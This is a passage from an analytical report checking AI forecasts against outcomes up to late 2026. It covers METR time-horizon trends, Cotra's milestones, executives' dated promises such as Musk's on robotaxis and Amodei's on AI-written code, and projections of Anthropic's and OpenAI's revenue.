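Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%, which makes k about 0.56. The same curve gives it a 40% chance at a 24-hour task, so doubling the length of a long task lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. METR's enlarged set had just 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With so few, the choice of tasks could change the success rate by nearly as much as doubling their length would. The 50% is also an average across tasks, and the chance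 of success on each one can be very different. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the trend by plotting the best models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), when the line from 2019 onwards had a doubling time of about seven months. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which would have implied ever-shorter doubling times.

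Some people expected an immediate, much steeper rise. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. He judged that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about half a year later than in that scenario.

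METR's revision of January 29, 2026, made the recent trend steeper as well, because the enlarged set of tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR did not remeasure models from before 2023, so the trend since 2019 hardly changed. The table also extends each trend to the end of 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 and had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on the old tasks.

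| Trend since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time horizon at the end of 2026, old trend | Time horizon at the end of 2026, new trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 26 hours | 40 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 62 hours | 110 hours |

Extrapolating the trend can therefore give anything from 20 to 110 hours. The newer trends are less certain because they are based on fewer models and a changed set of tasks, but the older one includes years when companies were building very different systems.

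### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, two weeks before that revision, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that she had started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case recent progress was faster. At the time, the trend since 2023 implied 26 hours, close to her median. METR's new tasks alone would have raised that trend's figure to 40 hours.

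On March 5, after the release of Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. The steepest trend in the table implies about the same. The figure reported from METR's November update was a work week, or about 40 hours. Compared with that, her January median was much too low, and her March guess looks too high so far. Neither conclusion is firm, because the human times behind the 40-hour figure are mostly estimates.

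Cotra had also named ten practical tasks. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence with help from two AI models, whose answers sometimes differed.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
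| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the new game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Events | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a short film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
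| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

AI progressed much faster in mathematics than she expected. She counted the last task as achieved "in spirit" because AI agents had settled open questions, though some readers doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the papers themselves. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one version of Pokémon after about 112,000 steps over months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished another in about 50 hours.

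AI lagged most in event planning. A birthday party requires no skill that AI obviously lacks, yet neither Cotra nor her AI assistants found a documented case of AI planning one. She was surer that AI had not planned a wedding, because companies would profit from offering the service and she thought she would have heard of the first one. Planning a wedding involves months of dealing with caterers, guests and a budget, which gives an unreliable agent many chances to make an expensive mistake. Software also can't automatically check whether a seating plan will offend a relative.

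Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still prove well calibrated, because they were for events happening by the end of the year, and a forecast like that can be accurate even if most of the events happen by summer. If AI completes the short video task by December 31 but not the party task, it will have completed four of the five easier tasks and, counting the mathematics paper, one of the five harder ones. Those rates would match the 80% and 20% probabilities she gave the two groups. She also warned that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

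### Forecasters who grade themselves

Each edition of the annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which are graded in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 67% counting partial ones too. The choice of measure matters most for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partial successes and three misses.

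The people who wrote the predictions also grade them, although they publish a reason for each grade. More seriously, the predictions carry no probabilities, which makes the 48% hit rate hard to judge. It would be excellent for events that had a one-in-ten chance and poor for events that were nearly certain. Many of the misses came true later. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and this happened after the deadline. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024 that gave half credit for partial successes, those about research scored 63%, while those about geopolitics and investment each scored 38%. Researchers and companies seem easier to predict than governments and dealmakers.

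The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It describes how AI could take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027, with figures for specific dates along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. That figure is an average across categories, but weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

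The scenario's SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, like the survey's. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. The scenario's forecast of time horizons at 80% success is harder to judge. Progress was close to a central trajectory from the group's model, at 1.04 times the predicted pace, but it was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

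At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeover of AI research that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change was partly because of METR's new tasks and new models, including Opus 4.6.

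People who expect powerful AI to arrive early do not seem to be better or worse short-term forecasters than others. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower on their benchmark forecasts than the rest, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 2022 tournament also showed no link between accuracy on near-term questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

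### Forecasts still open

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave January 25 as the closing date, and the questions resolve on conditions at the end of December, so there are no results yet. One question is about METR's doubling time. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market that copies this question. The market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, showed a 53% chance of less than four months. Whoever settles the market will have to decide whether METR's new tasks are comparable in difficulty to the old ones.

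Forecasts from the spring look too cautious even by the slowest trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports three groups' forecasts of the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Doubling every 196 days would have given 3.7 hours, and doubling every 131 days nearly 6. METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, toward the end of the survey, when many people may already have answered.

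At the other extreme, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast applies only to work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, and the author expects the time horizon at 90% success to be hours or days. The forecast could come true even though OpenAI's figure for its own research work is only about 12 minutes, because the two figures are for different work and different standards of reliability.

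## How have dated promises by executives and commentators turned out?

Executives and commentators choose and word their own predictions, and they rarely go back to check them. In surveys and tournaments, other people write the questions, usually with rules for settling the result. The table lists eight statements by executives and commentators, with verdicts as of early December 2026. These are well-known or easily dated claims, not a random sample, so the share that came true is not a base rate.

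| Speaker | Date | Statement | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla | April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Chamath Palihapitiya, investor | April 2023 | Six months of AI "is like 10 to 12 years in other technology solutions" | October 2023 | Unscorable |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
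| Anthropic | March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Still open |
| Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic | 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a list of tasks | End of 2025 | Met |
| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher | 2025 | "Models will be able to autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Met at a 50% success rate |
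| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | October 2025 | "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI will have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own account |
| Andrew Yang | February 2026 | "millions of white-collar workers are going to lose their jobs" because of AI | February to August 2027 | Still open |

### Palihapitiya's compounding

Palihapitiya made his claim on the All-In podcast on April 14, 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. He argued that AI was "compounding at 48 or 72 hours", which he thought most people could not picture. Half a year contains 91 cycles of 48 hours or 61 of 72 hours, but calculating growth also requires the gain per cycle. If each cycle adds a fraction g, then n cycles multiply the starting level by (1 + g)^n.

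| Gain per cycle | After 61 cycles | After 91 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.06 times | 1.10 times |
| 1% | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 335 times | about 5,800 times |

"Other technology" is just as vague, because Palihapitiya never said which kind he meant. One rough measure of AI progress is the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance, which halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, efficiency rises about 1.7-fold in half a year, or by 0.6% to 0.9% per cycle. A technology that improves by 5% a year would take almost eleven years to improve as much, which would make Palihapitiya right. A technology that doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades, would take only 18 months.

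### Amodei and AI-written code

Amodei's forecast has a number and a date, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. He also said that by March 2026 AI "may" be doing practically all programming, and people often drop the "may" when they repeat this.

The starting point was far below 90%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that ran an AI detector over code on GitHub, the site where most programmers store their work. The study found that nearly 30% of the code from the United States was AI-assisted at the end of 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code (code that engineers have accepted into the shared codebase) was in the low single digits before February 2025.

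When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude how the forecast had done. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but DX, a company that measures programmers' productivity, soon published a similar figure in its *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report*. The report, which covers more than 135,000 developers at 425 organizations, put the AI-written share of merged code at 22%.

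In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his forecast was "absolutely true" at Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged lines and that only a minority of teams were near 90%. However, Kahn (2026), in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast*, accepted that the forecast had come true at Anthropic by the end of 2025, but put the share of code written by AI at other software companies between 25% and 40%.

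Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things. The last row of the table uses data from *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which searched 5,682 widely used open-source projects for changes whose programmers had declared AI involvement.

| What counts as "the code" | Near the deadline | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | about 50% (October 2025) | more than 80% (May) |
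| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run only once | probably closer to 90% than to 50% (October 2025) | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate |
| Code at companies in DX's surveys | 22% (fourth quarter of 2025) | 51.9% (second quarter) |
| Changes to key open-source projects that declare AI use | 0.48% (August 2025) | 5.32% (July) |

The open-source figures are a minimum, since many programmers don't mention their tools. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) relies on developers' own estimates, which probably reflect how often they hand work to AI more than how many lines it produces. Anthropic's figure for merged code is conservative, because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Even so, no published figure shows AI writing 90% of merged code eight months after the deadline, and across the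 industry it was writing about half.

Amodei's forecast was more accurate than a naive forecast of "no change" for Anthropic, but much less accurate for the industry. He foresaw a huge change at Anthropic, slightly too early, and missed October's level by about 40 points, while "no change" would have missed it by nearly 50. For the industry, he was off by almost 70 points, while "no change" from 30% would have been off by less than 10, although the 30% and the 22% come from different methods.

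AI's share of the code also overstates its share of the work. AI tends to write more lines than people do, and DX found that the median proposed change grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year. If AI does half of a job but uses twice as many lines as a person would, it writes two thirds of the code. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high.

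### Musk and self-driving cars

Every year from 2018 to 2025, Musk forecast that Teslas would drive themselves that year or the next. In January 2021 he was "highly confident". In July 2023 he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." None of these forecasts of full autonomy came true on time.

Musk's narrower forecasts did better. In January 2025 he said Tesla would be "launching unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June." The service opened on June 22, but with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, so he was partly right. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without these monitors by August 2026. Musk also said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by June 28, 2025, and one did.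 That forecast covered a single trip a few weeks away, which Tesla could largely arrange itself.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States, though Tesla is not the largest operator. Its service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's December 3 shareholder meeting. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) gives a crowd-sourced count of just over 1,300 vehicles. Tesla did not say whether its 10 million miles include trips with a supervisor on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had passed 200 million miles by August. In October Musk declared victory after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week. Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert,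 2026).

Tesla's 1,300 vehicles are 0.13% of the million that Musk promised for 2020. A million robotaxis is now one of the targets in the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025.

In January 2026 he expected Tesla to have fully autonomous cars in "dozens of major cities by the end of the year". With four weeks left, it has them in eight and would need to at least triple that number. He also expected Europe and China to approve the version that needs a human supervisor by February. At the December meeting he was still hoping for both approvals that month, though nine EU countries had already given theirs.

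At the same meeting, Musk said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised system would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, notes that each country sets its own rules for driverless cars and that courts and insurers still have to decide who pays after a crash. People may also disagree about whether "work" means that the software is capable of driving everywhere or that governments allow it to. But Musk did give a probability, which most such promises lack. If the forecast fails, its Brier score will be 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible.

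### A yearly review of predictions

Each year Jessica Taylor collects dated AI predictions on the forum LessWrong and checks the ones that have come due. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she evaluated twelve predictions about 2025. She judged one correct, one partly correct, and ten wrong or probably wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated the pace of change. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, but the best model reached 37.2%. Another expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

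The tenth was Taylor's own. In 2023 she guessed that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle that is easy for people, but the new reasoning models succeeded.

Marcus made the one correct forecast. He said that by the end of 2025 no system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do one of them, a test of reading comprehension.

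Taylor warns that she used a convenience sample, and that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Her twelve hand-picked predictions therefore can't show how often forecasts in general are too high.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Schrittwieser's forecast came true early if it refers to METR's time horizon, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. But the model's time horizon at 80% success was only about one hour, so the forecast would look wrong to anyone who took it to mean that a model could dependably work a full day alone.

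OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had built Altman's research assistant. It defined this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged its own success. METR's November update offers some outside support, because it found that the best models could finish tasks of about a work week. Altman had only called the goal "plausible", so missing it would not have proved him wrong.

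Anthropic's forecast is far more ambitious. The company defines "powerful AI" as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. In autumn 2025 Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and proposed counting it as false if AI clearly could not automate AI research by July 2027. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet design and build its own successor unaided.

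The critics have also been too cautious. Redwood Research calculated that METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached that in the spring. Redwood also expected AI to speed up research engineering at the leading companies about twofold by early 2027. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026. Even if the true gain was half that, it would have matched Redwood's forecast a year early.

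Yang's forecast of job losses has the latest deadline. He gave it 12 to 18 months in a video that Fore reported on February 25, 2026, so the deadline falls between late February and late August 2027. Even then, the forecast will be hard to judge. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so "millions" of lost jobs would support it only if someone could show that AI was the cause. The clearest evidence so far, the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations, may partly reflect people whom companies never hired rather than people who lost jobs.

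### Why promises run high and surveys run low

Selection alone could explain much of this record. Suppose a thousand people forecast a test score and their errors average out to zero. If journalists quote only the ten highest forecasts, nearly all of those ten will prove too high, even though the group was right on average. A survey median, by contrast, includes the many respondents who expect nothing dramatic and would never post about it.

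Many of the people who speak up also gain from optimism. Ehsan notes that Tesla's shares cost about 196 times the profit per share that analysts expect for 2027, a price that makes sense only if driverless cars arrive roughly when Musk says. Redwood Research makes a similar point about Amodei, who benefits if people believe that progress is fast and that his forecast came true. These interests justify caution, but executives also see models months before the public does, and Amodei was right that AI was about to take over much of his company's programming.

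Vague wording makes a wrong forecast easier to defend. Investors sued Tesla in 2023 over Musk's statements about self-driving. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Amodei could defend his forecast because he had never specified which code he meant.

Forecasters also confuse what a system can do with how widely people use it. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers regard as a turning point. Yet AI's share of merged code at the companies DX surveys rose only from 22% to 27.4% the following quarter. Reock (2026) suggests in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* that most teams had not yet changed how they worked or learned to trust the output. The share then nearly doubled in a single quarter. Anthropic's engineers adopted their own tools much sooner,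 and Kahn suspects this gave Amodei a skewed sense of how fast other companies would follow.

This difference helps explain how AI capability can grow faster than survey respondents expect while its use spreads more slowly than executives promise. The surveys that underestimated AI mostly asked about test scores, and a record score requires only one company to succeed once. For AI to write 90 percent of the world's code, or for a million robotaxis to be in service, thousands of companies, customers and officials have to change what they do.

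It can't explain all the failed promises, because some were purely about capability. In 2024 Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which Taylor rates as mostly false. Selection seems the more likely explanation for those failures.

### How much does lateness matter?

Defenders of bold forecasts can reply that many came true a little late. One forecaster in Taylor's review expected a freely downloadable model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025, and DeepSeek released one in the fourth. Amodei's 90% forecast may now be true of Anthropic, and people now ride in Teslas with nobody at the wheel. Someone who dismissed all three forecasts in 2025 would have been more wrong than someone who believed them.

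But a forecaster who says "next year" every year will eventually be right if the event ever happens, so lateness should count against a forecast. One way to measure lateness is to compare the time elapsed with the time the forecaster originally allowed. Amodei allowed at most six months, and after fourteen months Anthropic could show only "more than 80%". Musk allowed five months for unsupervised taxis in Austin, and they took about nineteen. He allowed at most 20 months for a million robotaxis, and more than 90 months have passed.

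When a quantity grows exponentially, a short delay can also mean a large error in the predicted amount. If the quantity doubles every four months and reaches the predicted level eight months late, the forecast for the original date was four times too high.

How much a missed date matters depends on who relied on the forecast. A company that stopped hiring programmers in March 2025 because it expected AI to write 90% of its code soon could have been short of staff for more than a year. A student choosing a four-year degree that same month would have lost little by believing Amodei, because the change he described was well under way long before graduation.

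Delays weaken claims that are mainly about speed the most, like the one Yang relayed in March 2026. For a quantity to grow more in six months than in the previous ten years, it has to grow about fourfold a year. If the same gain can take eighteen months, growth of about 59% a year is enough, and many young software companies grow that fast.

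## How well have forecasts of AI companies' revenue done?

The people who answered AI Digest's survey for 2025 forecast most benchmarks fairly well, but they badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. They guessed too high on another question outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI noted that they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

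### Why the survey missed by $14 billion

Part of the error came from an old number. The organisers told respondents that the three companies' revenue stood at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. (This leaves out xAI, which was still small.)

The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the figure the respondents saw. Actual growth from the correct figure was about 4.8 times. The result was 1.9 times the forecast, and that error splits into two factors:

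1.9 ≈ (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

So the old starting figure and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error. In dollars, a correct starting figure would have removed about $6 billion of the $14 billion error, since 3.4 times $6.4 billion is $21.8 billion.

This assumes that respondents would have kept the same multiple. Anyone who noticed that the figure was old may already have raised their multiple to compensate, so a newer figure would have helped them less. Many of those who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple each year, which gives at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure.

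Respondents might also have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be much lower. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, while 22 were vague. Epoch AI doubts that this confusion explains much, because the organisers supplied an annualized figure, so anyone who multiplied it got an annualized forecast.

A naive forecast that revenue would keep growing at its 2024 rate would have done slightly better than the median forecast. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together roughly tripled their revenue in 2024. Another tripling would have brought it to about $20 billion at the end of 2025, which is still a third too low. That forecast would have looked bold at the time, because technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very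 rarely even double it in a year.

### From $1 billion to $81 billion

Growth sped up again in early 2026, mostly at Anthropic. The table gives each company's run rate as the company or the press reported it.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $0.9 billion | about $5.5 billion |
| Summer 2025 | $4 billion (July) | $13 billion (August) |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | about $21 billion |
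| Around the start of March 2026 | $19 billion | more than $25 billion |
| Early April 2026 | more than $30 billion | about $24 billion |
| May 2026 | more than $47 billion | no figure |
| Summer 2026 | $65 billion (end of July) | more than $40 billion (August) |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | no figure |
| End of November 2026 | no figure | about $50 billion |

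Anthropic itself announced its figures for the end of 2025, April and May, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the announcements on his blog (Willison, 2026). The October figure comes from an amendment to Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculated the September figure from the October one.

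OpenAI's figures are rougher. The $21 billion is the two companies' combined $30 billion minus Anthropic's share. The $24 billion is twelve times the $2 billion a month that OpenAI announced in the spring, and it probably reflects rounding rather than a fall in sales since February.

Based on the March and April figures, Anthropic's run rate was roughly $22 billion in mid-March, lower than the $26 billion implied by quarterly revenue alone. Yang's claim therefore holds for Anthropic by a wider margin.

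Recognized revenue offers a check on Anthropic's run rates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Amount added | Revenue times four | Run rates reported around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion | $19 billion | $9 billion to $30 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | $46 billion | $30 billion to more than $50 billion |
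| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | $68 billion | $65 billion to $71 billion |

In each quarter, four times Anthropic's recognized revenue falls within the range of its reported run rates, so the run rates do not seem to have been inflated relative to the revenue it later booked.

Revenue doubled every 2.3 months at the second quarter's growth rate, but every 5.4 months at the third quarter's. Growth also slowed in dollars. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that the third quarter was the first on record to add less revenue than the quarter before.

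Lower prices explain a little of this. Price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. Competition may explain more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames unpopular Anthropic models, problems with data retention and an impressive rival from OpenAI, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter anyway. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the 14% growth in October alone fits that so far.

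OpenAI's growth then stalled. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*, relays The Wall Street Journal's report that the company's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. If OpenAI had kept growing 3.4 times a year, as it did on average up to early 2026, its run rate would have risen by 23% in those two months. Rounding could hide a smaller rise, such as one from $48 billion to $52 billion, but not a rise of 23%.

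### When did Anthropic pass OpenAI?

Early in 2026, Epoch AI forecast when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in annualized revenue. It fitted an exponential curve to each company's figures from the time the company first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and the curves crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion. The 90% interval for the crossing date ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

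Epoch AI described this kind of extrapolation as "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because growth that fast often slows as a company gets larger. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed, to sevenfold a year since July 2025. At that rate, the crossing would come in December 2026.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported run rates crossed between early March and April 6, at around $25 billion. The main forecast put the crossing about five months too late, and the slower version put it more than eight months too late. The actual date fell inside the forecast interval, but the interval was 14 months wide, and Epoch AI had warned that it reflected only the noise in the data. Nearly all the error came from the forecast of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's run rate in August was more than $40 billion, close to the $43 billion that its curve implied, while Anthropic's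 had more than tripled in the first quarter.

The crossing date also depends on accounting. Cloud providers such as Amazon sell access to AI models to their own customers and keep part of the money. If a provider sells $100 of access and keeps $30, an AI company using gross accounting books $100 as revenue and $30 as an expense, while one using net accounting books only the $70 it receives as revenue. You and Bye explain that Anthropic uses the gross method for these sales and OpenAI uses the net method. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the two companies annualize their recent sales in roughly similar ways, so the accounting method is the biggest difference between their figures.

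The difference can be large. In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's run rate had reached $70 billion. Axios reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. On OpenAI's usual method, the run rate was about $50 billion. Comparing August's $40 billion with September's $70 billion suggests growth of 75% in about a month, but two thirds of that increase came from the change of method.

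The two September figures imply that gross accounting raises OpenAI's run rate by about 40%. If the same was true in the spring, OpenAI's run rate in early April would have been about $34 billion on Anthropic's method, compared with Anthropic's $30 billion. Anthropic would then have passed OpenAI around the beginning of May. At the end of September the two were almost level again, at $70 billion and $71 billion. The Information judged in April that Anthropic was probably already ahead, even after allowing for some of these accounting differences. That would be right if partners accounted for a smaller share of OpenAI's sales in April than in September. Either way, Anthropic passed OpenAI before August and within Epoch AI's interval.

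### The companies' own projections

Anthropic's private projections for 2026 were far too low, though executives tend to promise too much in public. The Information reported that in mid-December 2025 the company projected a revenue run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026 and had a more conservative goal of $28 billion. It passed the $28 billion goal by early April 2026.

| Projection | When it was made or reported | Projected | Result |
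|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2026 | Mid-December 2025 | $32 billion | $81 billion by October 31 |
| OpenAI's growth in 2026 | Early 2026 | about 2.2 times | about 2.4 times by the end of November |
| Anthropic's run rate by the end of July 2026 | June 1, 2026 | more than $50 billion | $65 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | June 1, 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |

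The projection for July comes from Fortune (2026), and the one for the second quarter comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. With a year to go, Anthropic's projection was too low by a factor of at least 2.5. With one month of the quarter left, its projection was too low by only 6%, but most of the quarter's revenue had already come in by then.

The naive forecast of "same growth as before" was much better than Anthropic's projection and much worse than OpenAI's. Anthropic's run rate grew about ninefold in 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion. Another ninefold rise gives $81 billion for the end of 2026, and Anthropic got there two months early. OpenAI's run rate grew about 3.8 times in 2025, and the same growth again would have given $80 billion. With one month left, it is at $50 billion, and OpenAI's budgeted growth of 2.2 times gives $46 billion. (Epoch AI,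 which relayed the budget, did not specify whether it referred to the run rate or to revenue for the year. The comparison assumes the run rate.)

Someone choosing between the two methods in January could not easily have known which company would keep its earlier pace. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI even seemed more likely to do so, because its trend was slightly steadier and showed no sign of a break.

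The companies' projections had Anthropic still behind OpenAI at the end of 2026, with $32 billion against about $46 billion. Yet in an interview published that December, which Fortune (2026) later quoted, Amodei said that "maybe even the most likely world" was one in which Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's within a year. His remark was bolder than his company's projection from the same month, and it turned out to be right.

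Incentives may explain the difference. Investors can hold a company to the projections it shows them, but not to a remark in an interview, so the company has reason to show them numbers it can beat.

### What a run rate can hide

To calculate its run rate, Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and multiplies them by 13, which makes 364 days. It then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Reuters had described this formula in May, as Willison (2026) noted, and Anthropic later set it out in its filing.

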